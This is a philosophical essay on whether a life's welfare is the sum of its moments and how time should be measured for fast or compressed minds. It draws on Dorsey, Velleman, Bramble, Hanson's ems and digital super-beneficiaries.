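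Bradley doubts that cows live purely in the moment. A cow that sees grass on a hill and walks over to eat it seems to want something in its own future. If it can care about the next ten minutes, Velleman should accept that a ten-minute stretch can be good for it. A day consists of many overlapping stretches like this, and it would be odd if each had value for the cow but the day had none.

The most serious problem for Velleman's view is that we constantly compare sequences of moments on behalf of animals. Suppose a vet can give a cow an injection that hurts for a minute and prevents a month of pain. Almost everyone thinks the injection is better for the cow. Velleman can say that the cow is worse off during that minute and better off at many later times, but not that it is better off overall. He might reply that the vet has a reason to prevent each painful moment, and that far more of these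 reasons favor the injection. But weighing these reasons also requires a rule for combining moments.

Other writers accept that an animal's life can go well or badly as a whole but disagree about whether its shape matters. Kauppinen sees no reason to think an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyous adulthood is better for a dog than the reverse, provided the two lives contain equal satisfaction. Browning and Veit (2022), in *The importance of end-of-life welfare*, agree that farm animals are unlikely to have a rich sense of their own life stories, but suggest that a simpler pattern of things being bad and then getting better might matter to them. They cite evidence that animals show frustration when conditions turn out worse than expected, and propose adapting Kahneman's pain experiments to test whether animals prefer unpleasant experiences that ease off at the end. Frustration alone is weak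 evidence that shape matters, because it already lowers the animal's momentary welfare. A preference for pain that eases off would be more relevant, although the students who showed this preference in the cold-water experiment may have been mistaken.

### Fast minds without a view of their lives

A mind might feel pleasure and pain and run a thousand times faster than normal, but be unable to think about its life as a whole. If the cow argument is right, this mind has no lifetime welfare at any speed, so there is no total that requires a measure of time. Twenty good years would also never be better for the mind, overall, than one. The vet's injection is a good reason to reject that conclusion.

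Kauppinen's treatment of the dog is more plausible. The mind has no story, so its life is worth the sum of its moments. Measuring those moments by the clock instead of by experience divides its entire value by a thousand. A compressed human life also has a smaller sum by clock time, but on Velleman's or Kauppinen's view it keeps the value of its story. The choice of time measure therefore matters most for minds that can't have a story.

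A mind's speed doesn't determine whether it belongs in this group. The woman who lives 80 years in a day never plans more than a day ahead by the clock, but she can spend her thirties saving for retirement. Slowing a cow down until its life lasted a thousand years would not help it think about next spring. Being Episodic in Strawson's sense doesn't put a fast mind in this group either. Strawson, who describes himself as Episodic, knows that he has a past and a future, and he could care about his whole life even if he usually doesn't.

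## Whether brief episodes and long projects keep their value at high speed

Dorsey's Lost Weekend and Found Weekend contain the same football game and the same hangover in opposite orders, and he judges them equally good. This could be because a weekend is short or because nothing in these weekends affects anyone's long-term plans. If the reason is shortness, order may also be unimportant in a whole life lived in a weekend. If the reason is that no plans are affected, the speed of such a life shouldn't matter.

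### People who exist from Friday to Sunday

Dorsey thinks that anyone who prefers a life that gets better over time should also prefer a year or a weekend that does, but he finds the preference less and less plausible as the period gets shorter. A defender could say that shape matters only in whole lives. Dorsey calls this ad hoc, and imagines people who come into existence on Friday and cease to exist on Sunday. The weekend is their whole life, but he still thinks a weekend that improves is no better for them than one that declines.

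A reviewer of Dorsey's paper doubted that three days could be a life, since three pages of a novel aren't a story. Dorsey answers that such a life may not have much of a story but can certainly have a shape. This seems right, because someone's welfare can rise or fall over three days. Three pages of a novel aren't a story because too little happens in them, but a whole novel printed on three pages in tiny type would still be one.

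Dorsey also considers the objection that the two weekends are the same sequence, except that the Found Weekend starts with drinking on Thursday. He replies that we can divide a life into periods however we like, and that any view that shape matters must apply to all of them. The people who exist for only three days have no Thursday, so one of them starts life with a hangover without having drunk anything.

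Glasgow accepts that the Found Weekend is better, as he should if even brief gains and losses count. Slote's position is less clear. His preference for the prime of life doesn't apply, because Friday and Sunday fall within the same stage of a normal life. Dorsey thinks Slote's separate preference for later goods does apply, but he is willing to withdraw the objection if he has misread Slote.

It also depends on what "later" means. Suppose the three days are at levels 9, −3 and −1 in the Lost order and at −3, −1 and 9 in the Found order, so each life totals 5 if we count in days. If the weight on each moment rises from 1 to 2 over the person's life, the Lost life is worth about 4.2 and the Found life 11.5. If the weight is 1 + t/100, where t is age in experienced years, both lives are worth about 5 and differ by less than 0.001. Neither rule changes the ranking of two lives when we compress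 both equally, so we need a truncated life to see how different the rules are. Anyone who shares Dorsey's judgment about the weekends has a reason to weight by experienced age.

Not everyone will share this view. Fletcher thinks that even a dying infant's few days go better if they improve over time, and he would presumably prefer the life that ends with the football game. A hangover is also mild. If the bad day were one of agony, more people might care whether it came first or last, although some of them would be imagining the dread of what was coming.

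### Eighty years between Friday and Sunday

To consider a life's shortness apart from a lack of plans, suppose that Nospmis, Dorsey's armed robber who becomes a basketball coach, lives to 80 in a world where everything runs about 9,700 times faster than normal. Her life lasts from the start of Friday to the end of Sunday. She goes to prison late on Friday evening, coaches through much of Saturday and spends Sunday as a popular broadcaster. O. J. Simpson, his life compressed into the same weekend, is famous by Friday night and loses his reputation on Saturday afternoon.

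If there is something good about Nospmis's recovery at normal speed, it is hard to see what she loses at high speed. She still spends years learning to coach, and her players still have time to come to trust her. So the fact that a weekend is short by the clock doesn't explain why the order of a game and a hangover seems unimportant.

Order might still be unimportant in an ordinary weekend because the weekend contains so little *experience*. Dorsey's pleasure machines count against this, because the people wired to them have a whole lifetime of experience, and he still sees no value in the order of their pleasures. Those lives resemble the weekends in that nobody in them is trying to do anything that takes long.

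The table compares a rising life with a falling one, first with three days of experience in each and then with eighty years. Each life lasts three days by the clock, and the weights and endings are based on experienced time.

| View | Three days of experience | Eighty years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Later goods count more, by share of life completed | Rising life much better | Rising life much better |
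| Later goods count more, by experienced age | Almost no difference | Rising life better |
| Gains and losses count | Rising life better | Rising life better |
| The ending counts extra | Rising life better | Rising life better |
| Relations between events count | No difference without a project | Depends on the projects |

Only the views in the second and last rows fit both Dorsey's judgment about the weekends and the thought that Nospmis's recovery still matters at high speed. These views disagree about the pleasure machines, where weighting by experienced age favors the rising life.

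Order can also matter within a few hours if a project is at stake. Dorsey begins his paper with an episode of the television drama *Mad Men* in which a young advertising executive, Guy MacKendrick, becomes head of the agency. Later in the episode, a drunk employee runs over his foot with a lawn mower, and his superiors consider his career finished. If the accident had come before the promotion, things would have gone better for him because his career would have survived the accident.

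Glasgow compares a year in which someone starts lonely and unemployed and ends in love and happily employed with a year in which the reverse happens. He stipulates that luck brings or takes away the love and the work, so neither year contains more achievement. Kauppinen agrees that the upward year seems better, but he thinks people assume that the person wants work and love all along. Her search then succeeds in one year and fails in the other, so the two years do differ as stories. This explanation is difficult to test, because someone who never wanted work or love might not be much better off for getting them.

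### How long a long-term project is

Dorsey thinks it is plausible that a project could be more valuable just because it is long-term. A project that structures and unifies someone's life "over the long haul" may, he suggests, have a special value that short projects lack, but he says others can accept his view of shape without this addition. Kauppinen's formula for narrative value has no term for length.

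If length does add value, we need a way to measure it. By the clock, Nospmis's coaching career lasts less than a day, so she would lose whatever value a long career has. Very slow minds are a harder case for measuring by the clock. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports the economist Robin Hanson's middle estimate that the slowest "ems", human minds emulated on computers, would run at a ten-billionth of human speed. Slowing them further would save little, because it reduces the computing power they need but not the memory. At that speed, an em would experience a thousand years as about three seconds. If it wanted something throughout those years, the wish would be a passing thought rather than a long project.

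Kalish's thesis, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, argues that a love lasting decades gives a life more meaning than one lasting months, other things equal, because each moment of it is meaningful and there are more of them. Similarly, fulfilling a wish you have had for years counts for more than fulfilling one you have had for minutes. On this view, the value of a long love accumulates moment by moment, as the badness of a long headache does, so the same measure of time should apply to both. Two loves of twenty years contain as many meaningful moments as one of forty, but if what unifies a life has special value, as Dorsey suggests, the single love may be worth more.

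Experienced time is a better measure of a project's length than clock time, but it isn't enough. A man who applies for a patent at twenty, forgets about it and receives it at sixty has not had a forty-year project. We can't go by the share of a life that a project takes up, either. Someone who exists for three days and spends all of them building a sandcastle has not had a long project, even though it took up her whole life.

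Dorsey more helpfully describes a long-term project as one that ties together many events throughout a person's life. These events normally take a lot of experienced time, which may be why length seems important, but compressing a life doesn't remove any of them.

### Fast minds among slower people

Nospmis keeps her projects because everyone around her speeds up too. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, instead imagines a society of ems who run at many different speeds. The typical one, a "kilo-em", runs 1,000 times faster than a human. He expects speeds to fall into clumps, each about eight times faster than the one below. Even between neighboring clumps, a slower em's one-hour delay would seem like a full working day to a faster one.

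Distance is also a problem. Hanson says kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometers and back, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second.

Many projects require both a person's own work and events that happen at their own pace. Suppose a project takes *a* years of the person's own experienced work, followed by *b* clock years of waiting for something outside her control. If her speed factor is *s*, she experiences the whole project as lasting

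a + sb

years. In a compressed life the outside events speed up too, so the project takes a + b experienced years at any speed.

Suppose a medical researcher spends five years, by her own experience, designing a drug, and patients living at normal speed then test it for six months. If she also lives at normal speed, the project takes 5.5 years. At a speed factor of 20, the trial lasts ten years for her, so the project takes fifteen. At 1,000, it would take 505. If she starts at 30 and dies at 80, both ages measured by her own experience, she will learn the result only if her speed factor is 90 or less.

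Suppose the drug works, but she dies before the trial ends. On Kauppinen's view, her death takes little away from the value of her work. Her effort contributed just as much to an equally worthwhile goal, and she deserved success just as much. He says that if a person's goal is reached after her death, this raises her welfare at the earlier times when she was working towards it, because it turns out she wasn't wasting her time.

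The rest of her career changes more. At normal speed, she would have time in fifty years for nine such projects in a row, each using what she learned from the last. At a speed factor of 20, she would have time for three. At 1,000, she could design ten drugs without seeing any trial results. If the first drug had a simple flaw, she might repeat it in the other nine. Kauppinen counts what earlier efforts contribute to later goals, so on his view the career at 1,000 is a worse story even if some of the drugs succeed.

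The mismatch also affects views that depend on the welfare profile. If the researcher never hears of her success, the news can't raise her welfare, so there is no gain for Glasgow to count. At a speed factor of 20, she hears at age 45 instead of 35 and a half. If later goods count for more, her pleasure at the news adds more to the value of her life because she waited longer for it, though the wait may have done her more harm than this adds.

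Hanson's ems can change speed by changing hardware, so the researcher could slow to normal speed during the trial and wait only six months. But her colleagues, still running 1,000 times faster, would live through 500 years in that time. She can't match the speed of both the trial and her colleagues. Hanson expects many ems to belong to teams that start together, end or retire together and socialize mostly among themselves. Such a team would keep her at the same speed as her colleagues, but not as the patients in the trial.

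Some projects don't depend on anyone slower. Hanson suggests that very fast ems, alone or in small teams, might spend their whole experienced lives building a single piece of software. Speed would also protect such a project from some kinds of bad luck. Kauppinen imagines someone who has almost solved a mathematical problem when a meteor hits the house. A mathematician who thinks 1,000 times faster faces a thousandth of the meteor risk per year of experienced work.

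Friendship is harder to protect. *One Life to Lead*, which reviews a book by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in the London Review of Books, describes strong and lasting attachments as the most important content of a life and part of what gives it a shape. Suppose a kilo-em has a three-hour dinner every week with a friend who runs at normal speed, and slows down to match him while they eat. She lives through almost nineteen years between dinners. If they first meet when she is 20, she next sees him at about 39, 58 and 76. After the fourth dinner, they have spent twelve hours together over a period that lasted 56 years for her and three weeks for him.

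We can't learn much about how good this friendship is from its length, whether we count it as 56 years or three weeks. She may have thought of him for decades, but they have hardly had time for the shared troubles and habits that usually make a long friendship valuable. Hanson mentions couples whose partners run at different speeds. If one ran only twice as fast as the other, they might manage, as couples do when one often travels for work.

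In a comment on Kalish's thesis, one reader says they care about both kinds of time because they care about the world's state as well as their own, and it would be bad to miss time in which they could change the world. This is a good reason for the researcher to care about the clock. Six clock months are enough for one trial, however many years she lives through during them. But the clock matters here because it limits what she can do, and it doesn't follow that an hour of her happiness counts for less.

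Running too slowly can also ruin a project, and in the economy Robin Hanson describes, a faster em can more easily finish a life's work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says an em might have a useful career of about a century of subjective time. A kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human, would complete that career in 36.5 days. He also expects the em economy to double every few weeks. If a doubling takes three weeks, the economy would double fewer than two times during a kilo-em's career. An em that runs only 100 times faster than a human would take a year to complete the same career, during which the economy would double about seventeen times and grow more than 100,000-fold. Hanson expects ems slower than kilo-ems to find that their jobs change before their careers end.

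### Copies made for one task

In Hanson's scenario, most of the work is done by "spurs", which are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by the close of it. Many of their tasks take an hour of experienced time, which is 3.6 seconds by the clock for a spur running at 1,000 times human speed. At human speed, the same task would take an hour by the clock, but the spur wouldn't do or feel any more. If a spur is a new person, its life is truncated whatever its speed.

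Unlike a newborn or Dorsey's weekend people, a spur starts with decades of memories and plans. Hanson says ems would think of the spur's hour as a part of their own lives that they choose not to remember, and would not regard its end as death.

Suppose a programmer has worked on one system for thirty years and makes a spur to fix a fault in it. If the ems are right that the spur is the same person as the programmer, its hour is a small part of a thirty-year project. If the spur is a new person, it still shares the project's goal and helps to achieve it, so its hour can have narrative value on Kauppinen's view. But it has used its abilities for only an hour, and someone else spent thirty years developing them. It may therefore deserve less credit. If so, the same hour is worth less to the spur than it would be to a programmer who had lived through those years.

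Hanson notes that using spurs saves money but gives up the chance to learn from the task. This matters if learning from a misfortune can redeem it. A spur that spends its hour on a hopeless approach can send back a warning that may help the programmer. But the spur has no later life in which to benefit from the lesson, so if it is a separate person, the lesson can't redeem the hour for it.

Treating spurs as parts of one longer life creates a different problem. If a programmer makes five spurs and keeps working alongside them, the six of them together have six hours of experience in one clock hour. An additive theorist can add up all six. But the programmer's welfare profile is no longer a single curve. Welfare may be rising for some spurs while it falls for others, and none of these hours comes before or after another. Anyone who thinks that later goods count for more, or that a life should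 slope upward, would need a new rule for lives that branch. Dorsey's and Kauppinen's views need less change, since six hours of work can contribute to the same project even when they happen at the same time.

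## Assigning the value of shape to moments, and welfare per hour

A spur that spends its one hour repairing a program may have a better hour because someone spent thirty years building the program. If so, the spur's welfare during that hour already reflects a much longer story. Adding up the welfare in each hour would then count the story too, and the additive and narrative views could both be right.

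### Putting the story into the moments

Dorsey defends this possibility. He still adds up welfare across moments, but he rejects Velleman's claim that how well someone is doing at a moment depends only on that moment. He imagines someone who wanders into a theater full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, a major award in American college football. That may be good for him, but the same moment would surely be better for a player who had worked towards it for years. Later events count as well. O. J. Simpson won the Heisman, and Dorsey thinks it did him less good at the time than it would have if it had led to lasting success.

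Let w(t) be how well a moment goes considered alone, and let r(t) be how much its relations to other times raise or lower it. Lifetime welfare is then

W = ∫ [w(t) + r(t)] dm(t)

where m is the time measure, as before. Suppose Velleman's politician spends ten years out of power at level 2 and ten years in office at level 8. Taken alone, his moments add up to 100 units, and they would also add up to 100 if he had won the lottery and enjoyed himself just as much. If earning his success raises each of the twenty years by one level, the total becomes 120, while the lottery version stays at 100. An additive theorist can therefore agree with Velleman about which life is better.

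Dorsey thinks it matters little whether we assign the value of a life's shape to its moments or only to the whole life, since either way we rank lives in the same order and have the same reasons for acting. He concludes that the importance of shape gives us no reason to accept or reject the additive view.

At high speed, it does matter whether the value of shape is a level or a lump. If r(t) is a level, its contribution depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the politician lives a thousand times faster and we measure by the clock. His earned success then adds 0.02 units instead of 20, so the value of his story shrinks along with everything else. If the value is instead a lump, it is worth 20 units however long the events take and by either measure of time. But a lump again allows a fast life to be good at every moment and worse than nothing overall, because a failed project subtracts as much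 as it did at normal speed.

Dorsey doesn't choose between levels and lumps. Levels also have an awkward result. If the extra value of winning a trophy were a level and all of it fell within the ceremony, a two-hour ceremony would be worth twice as much to the winner as a one-hour one. He could avoid this by spreading the value over the whole project, including the years of practice.

### Equal sums and two kinds of shape

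James Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that Dorsey needs a stronger claim than the one he defends. The Heisman case suggests that relations between events *can* affect how well a moment goes. The additive view requires that they affect lifetime welfare *only* by affecting how well moments go. If a hard-won trophy improved the winner's evening and also added directly to his lifetime welfare, the welfare of his moments would not add up to the welfare of his life. Brown grants that the stronger claim is simpler and avoids counting the same relation twice.

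But he thinks it undermines the example that first persuaded people. Velleman's uphill and downhill lives have equal sums of momentary welfare. If those sums leave out the relations between events, then including the relations makes the uphill sum larger, and the additive view can explain why the uphill life is better without a theory of shape. If the sums already include the relations, the additive view implies that the two lives are equally good, which shape theorists deny.

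The "shape" of a life can mean the curve of basic goods, such as happiness and achievement, or the curve of everything good or bad for a person at each time. Stephen Campbell draws this distinction in *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015). He argues that the shape of the basic curve can be good or bad for someone at particular moments, but that the shape of the complete curve can't be good or bad for her at all.

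Campbell's argument about the complete curve uses Charlie Chaplin as an example. Suppose it is good for a person to have the complete curve that Chaplin had, and that Chaplin got this benefit at some time in his life. If the curve includes the benefit, then having the curve helped to produce it. If the curve doesn't include the benefit, then it was not complete. One could say that the benefit came at no particular time, but Campbell doubts that this makes sense. Someone who learned that she had suffered a serious harm that was not bad for her at any past, present or future moment might reasonably not mind.

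Having separated the two curves, Dorsey can say that Velleman's lives have equal sums of basic welfare and unequal sums of complete welfare. James Brown objects that a reply of this kind takes Dorsey's view for granted, so the example can no longer support that view. This seems too strict, because we can compare two lives with the same pleasures and successes in opposite orders, and judge one of them better, before we have any opinion about where the extra value belongs. The comparison is then some evidence that order matters, though it is no evidence that the extra value belongs to the moments, and Dorsey never said it was.

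Campbell places the badness of a decline at every moment of the declining life, including its happy childhood, though he thinks the effect at each moment is fairly small. But even a small effect can make extra time near the end of a life lower its total welfare. If a decline lowers someone's welfare by half a level at every moment of her life, an extra year that would otherwise be at level 0.4 reduces her total. He could avoid this by letting the effect vary over time, since he doesn't think a shape must matter equally at all times.

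### When welfare today depends on tomorrow

James Brown also objects that Dorsey lets the future affect how well someone is doing now. Suppose the athlete who trained for his trophy becomes so conceited that a year later he insults all his friends at a party and loses them. On Dorsey's view, he may have been doing much worse on the night he won than anyone thought. Brown finds this implausible. It would mean that nobody could know how well off they were until their life was over, and perhaps not even then, if events after death can be good or bad for a person.

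Dorsey accepts that welfare can depend on the future, but he points out that the trophy still benefits the athlete on the night he wins it, and later events only help determine how much. The distinction between when he benefits and how much is real, but the athlete still can't tell that night how well he is doing. The more important question is whether there is yet a fact to know. If future events are as real as present ones, his welfare that night is already settled, though unknown. If the future is open, his welfare that night is partly unsettled too.

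A related worry concerns sacrifice. Bramble's *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* quotes Ben Bradley's example of Kate, a pianist who practices hard all September and then gives a wonderful concert. We would normally say that Kate gave up some welfare in September to have more later, but if the concert made her September better, it is hard to see what she gave up. Dorsey has a good answer. If a lazy September would have been at level 6, and the concert's success raises her September of practice from level 3 to level 4, Kate still gave up two levels.

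Campbell gives an example that supports Dorsey's view. A woman spends years and a lot of money on a law degree that she will never get, and nothing good will come of trying. She is wasting her time now, and that seems worse for her than doing the same work successfully. James Brown would say that the waste makes the whole period worse for her without making any moment in it worse. Both descriptions fit what people say about wasted years, so the example gives little reason to prefer either one.

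This drawback is greater for a fast mind among slow people, such as the researcher at a speed factor of 1,000, who dies long before her drug trial ends. On Dorsey's view, how well she was doing each day she worked on the drug's design depends on what happens to patients who had not yet started treatment. Most people find out within their lifetimes whether their main projects worked, but she and many others like her could not.

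### Counting expectations instead of outcomes

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to include a life's story in the welfare of its moments without this dependence on the future. They divide momentary welfare into a *discrete* part, such as the moment's pleasure, a *retrospective* part, which comes from what has already happened, and an *expectational* part, which comes from what the person expects or could reasonably expect. In their example, an actor called Val works in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The award is better for Val because of the years of obscurity, whether or not Val thinks about them. Hersch and Weltman think this is still a fact about the present, since it is true in 2005 that Val *has* worked for those years.

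Hersch and Weltman borrow an example from Dorsey to show how they treat the future. Albert, a physicist, dies a year before his life's research is complete, and his student Joan finishes it. He could reasonably expect this because he had trained good students and built the tools they needed. On their view, this expectation was good for him while he lived, and his life would have been no worse if a freak accident had stopped Joan. They accept this consequence and compare it to judging an investment by its expected return when the banker made it. Many people will still think that Albert's life went better because his work succeeded. Hersch and Weltman suggest that these people may be thinking of the value of the research, or of its value to Joan.

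It is less clear why the past and the future should count so differently. Hersch and Weltman count Val's past as it really was, even if Val has forgotten it, but count Albert's future only as he could have expected it. If "Val worked for years" can be a fact about the present, someone could say the same of "Albert's research will succeed". Treating the two differently avoids odd results, which is a reason to do it but doesn't explain why the past and the future should differ in this way.

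Hersch and Weltman's account can also favor early success. They say a prize can go on improving the winner's life until death. If having won adds half a level from then on, and two winners die at 85, the one who won at 35 gains 25 units and the one who won at 75 gains 5. Slote would expect the later win to count for more. Hersch and Weltman leave such details to whichever theory of welfare one prefers, so they could reply that the effect fades, or that a longer struggle makes the later win worth more per year.

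This flexibility makes their view hard to refute, but it also means the view settles few cases. To answer cases like Haydn and the oyster, they suggest assigning much higher numbers to the excellent moments. But raising Haydn's level from 80 to 8 million only means that the oyster has to float for about 62 billion years instead of 616,000. A better reply is that a barely good life may contain none of the things that are really good for anyone, so its years add nothing however many there are.

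For compressed lives, the new atomism gives the same results as Dorsey's view with levels. All three parts of momentary welfare last for some time, so the clock measure shrinks them equally and the experienced measure does not change them. The new atomism handles the case of the fast researcher better, because her welfare while she works depends on what she could expect of the trial, not on its result.

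### Bramble's whole lives

Bramble thinks all these attempts to value moments are a mistake, because people have only lifetime welfare and no level of welfare at a time. When we ask how a friend is doing, we may be asking about her health or her mood, or whether recent events are contributing to a good life, but there is no further fact about how well off she is this week. On his view, the welfare curve measures nothing, and the question of whether an uphill life is better than a downhill one is badly posed.

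His main argument starts from the premise that real welfare matters in itself, so that more of it makes things better and gives us reasons to act. He thinks only lifetime welfare matters in this way. Parents of a newborn want her to have a good life, and they want her childhood to be happy as part of that life, not as something extra. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds. If every second, every pair of seconds and every longer stretch counted separately, in addition to the whole life, people would have absurd amounts of welfare.

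Additive theorists agree that we shouldn't count anything twice. They think the value of a life consists of the value of its moments, much as the weight of a wall consists of the weights of its bricks. A brick's weight is real even though nobody adds it to the weight of the wall. Bramble answers that lifetime welfare might have consisted of something else, in which case the moments might not have mattered. An additive theorist will deny that this is possible, and Bramble doesn't show that it is.

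His other argument is that there is no believable theory of momentary welfare. Experiences take time, but a moment has no length. Suppose the shortest possible pleasure takes one second and someone's life lasts a minute. If we divide the minute into sixty separate seconds, a one-second pleasure that starts halfway through one of them doesn't fit within any of them. If we instead count every overlapping one-second stretch, there are infinitely many, and the person's total welfare could be infinite.

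This would be a serious problem if momentary welfare were an amount, but it is a level, like a car's speed. We can integrate speed to get a distance without omitting any of the journey or counting any of it twice. But a car has a speed at an instant only because it moves for longer than an instant. A level of welfare likewise depends on at least a little of what happens just before and after its instant, and Dorsey can ask why it shouldn't also depend on what happens at more distant times.

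In *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, Bradley points out that people constantly talk about welfare at particular times, as when they say that a life starts badly and gets better, and that this talk seems to make sense. He also argues that Bramble disagrees with his opponents less radically than it appears. That is plausible, because Bramble allows events to contribute to a life. We could draw a curve of those contributions, and if they added up, the area under it would be the person's lifetime welfare, whatever we called the curve's height.

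### Pleasures that add nothing

The contributions may not be additive, though. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, suggests that a pleasure exactly like one you have already had may add nothing to your life. He compares the pleasure in a life to the color in a painting. A miniature copy of a Jackson Pollock with many bright colors is more colorful than a huge Rothko in one or two drab colors, and extending the Rothko would not make it more colorful. If so, another lick of a lollipop that feels no different from the earlier ones would not make a life better, and another short, mild headache would not make it worse.

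Bramble states this cautiously in the 2014 paper, as something a hedonist could say, and he doesn't commit himself to hedonism there. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as a claim about what determines how a whole life goes, which leaves room for a hedonist who doesn't add. The view applies only to pleasures with nothing at all new in them. On this view, lifetime welfare for a hedonist is a sum over *kinds* of pleasure and pain:

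W = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Each p represents how pleasant or unpleasant one kind of experience was the first time. The formula doesn't include duration, so neither clock time nor experienced time matters in itself. Simone and all her copies have equally good lives because they go through the same kinds of experience, and this conclusion doesn't require a theory of felt duration. The oyster's warm bath counts only once, so Haydn's life remains better however long the oyster lives. Experienced time still matters indirectly, because having many kinds of experience takes time.

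Pain is an obvious problem for Bramble's view. If repetition makes further pain harmless, a patient has no reason to prefer six minutes of unvarying agony to an hour of it. Bramble could reply that an hour of agony varies in practice, because fear and exhaustion build up and feel different from the initial pain. That reply would work for most patients, but not for Mogensen's mind without memory. On Bramble's view, a year of constant pain would be no worse for that mind than a second of it.

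*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) turns this into a dilemma. If repeated pains count but repeated pleasures don't, pleasure and pain affect welfare in implausibly different ways. If neither counts, a life of eternal pleasure may be no better than a life of eternal suffering. Suppose two people have had all the same kinds of experience by the age of forty. One then feels a familiar pleasure forever, and the other a familiar torment. Neither has any new kind of experience, so the view implies that their lives are equally good, which is very hard to believe.

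It also isn't clear when two pleasures are of the same kind. If a second hearing of a symphony counts as new because it feels slightly different, almost everything counts as new, and longer lives will usually be better. If kinds are defined more broadly, a second happy friendship might add nothing. The view is most convincing for trivial pleasures, which involve only small amounts of welfare.

### What a speed factor multiplies

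People who compare minds of different speeds often want to know how much welfare each gets per hour. The calculation looks simple. If a mind has an average welfare level of q and a speed factor of s, then in h clock hours it gets

q × s × h

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use reasoning of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. A digital mind might become one in several ways, including by running faster. A mind that runs thousands of times faster than a brain could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. They add the condition that welfare must depend on subjective time rather than clock time. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts, many of whom expected the total welfare capacity of digital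 minds to grow quickly, perhaps matching that of billions of humans within a decade of the first digital mind.

Speeding up a life multiplies its welfare per hour, but doesn't by itself make the life better. If the woman whose welfare runs 2, 4, 8, 6 lives her 80 years in one day, her welfare accrues at 146,000 units per clock year, but her lifetime total is still 400 units. For speed to give her a very high lifetime welfare, she must also live for many clock years. At a speed factor of 1,000, a mind that lasts 80 clock years lives through 80,000 experienced years, and at welfare level 5 its lifetime total is 400,000 units.

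That total assumes additivity. If we judge lives by their average level, the mind is exactly as well off as a human at level 5. Velleman wouldn't derive the value of its life from any rate of welfare, because he thinks we also need to know the life's story. If repeated pleasures add nothing, the later millennia count only to the extent that they bring something new.

But giving up plain addition can also increase the fast mind's advantage. Suppose later goods count for more, with a weight of 1 + t/100, where t is age in experienced years. A human who spends 80 years at level 5 then has a life worth 560 units, and a mind that spends 80,000 experienced years at the same level has one worth about 160 million. The ratio is about 286,000, compared with 1,000 under plain addition. Few people who hold that later goods count for more would want this result, and they could reduce the ratio by letting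 the weight stop growing at some age.

The calculation also assumes that welfare is measured by experienced time. If it is measured by clock time, s drops out and the fast mind gets no more welfare per hour than a human at the same level. The objections to measuring welfare by felt duration are therefore also objections to this route to very high welfare, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge in their condition. Someone who gives experienced time only a 10% chance of being the right measure might still expect a fast hour to be worth about 101 ordinary ones, since 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. That figure assumes that an ordinary hour is worth one unit on both measures. She could instead assume that a fast hour is worth 1,000 units on both, and neither assumption is obviously right. On the second assumption, an ordinary hour is worth 1 by experienced time and 1,000 by clock time, which averages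 900.1 with the same weights, so the fast hour is only about 1.1 times as good.

Computing costs make the time measure matter even more. Suppose that running one mind 1,000 times faster takes as much computing as running 1,000 minds at normal speed. In a clock year, either option produces 1,000 experienced years, worth 5,000 units at level 5 if welfare is measured by experienced time. If it is measured by clock time, the 1,000 ordinary minds still get 5,000 units, but the fast mind gets 5. So speed doesn't produce more welfare from the same computing on either measure, unless fast hardware is cheaper to run per experienced hour.

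Finally, the calculation assumes **an unchanged profile**. On the additive view, a mind sped up 1,000 times whose average level falls from 5 still gets more welfare per hour than a human at level 5, as long as its average stays above 0.005. But the average could also fall below zero. For example, an upload might spend a tenth of its experienced time on work it enjoys, at level 8, and the rest waiting for slow humans to answer, at level −1. Its average would be −0.1, so it would get −100 units per clock year. Because speed also multiplies negative welfare, anyone who hopes to create super-beneficiaries by speeding up minds first needs to know whether those minds will have anything good to do.

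### Two populations

Even when all three assumptions hold, welfare per clock hour can be a poor guide to which population is better off. Suppose two groups each have a hundred people, all at level 5 throughout life. People in one group run at normal speed and live for 80 years. People in the other run a thousand times faster and die after 20 experienced years. We measure lifetime welfare by experience.

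| | Ordinary group | Fast group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each life by the clock | 80 years | 7.3 days |
| Experienced length of each life | 80 years | 20 years |
| Welfare of the whole group per clock hour | 0.057 | 57 |
| Lifetime welfare of each person | 400 | 100 |

The fast group has a thousand times more welfare per clock hour for as long as it exists, but everyone in the ordinary group has a better life as a whole than anyone in the fast group. Because the groups are the same size, we can prefer the ordinary one without a theory of how to add up different people's lives.

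Bramble thinks that public policy should be about whole lives, and that governments are wrong to ask how well off people are now and how to make them better off later. He refers to Broome's contrast between a "snapshot" approach, which combines everyone's welfare at each time and then combines the times, and a "people" approach, which starts with each person's whole life. The people approach is better here because the hourly figure leaves out how long anyone lives. This is true even if Bramble is wrong that momentary welfare is unreal.

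Suppose, though, that new people replace the fast group every time it dies out. Over 80 clock years there would be 4,000 such groups, or 400,000 people with 100 units each. Their total lifetime welfare would be 40 million units, against 40,000 for the ordinary group, so someone who adds up whole lives now agrees with someone who counts by the hour that the fast groups are better. Someone who compares average lifetimes still prefers the ordinary group, as does someone who thinks a new life improves a population only if it is worth more than, say, 150 units. These people disagree about population ethics, and a theory of how moments combine within a life can't settle that disagreement.

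The people in the fast group have worse lives because their lives are cut short, not because they are fast. If they lived for 80 experienced years instead of 20, each would live for about 29 days by the clock and have 400 units, like the people in the ordinary group. The group's welfare per clock hour would still be 57.
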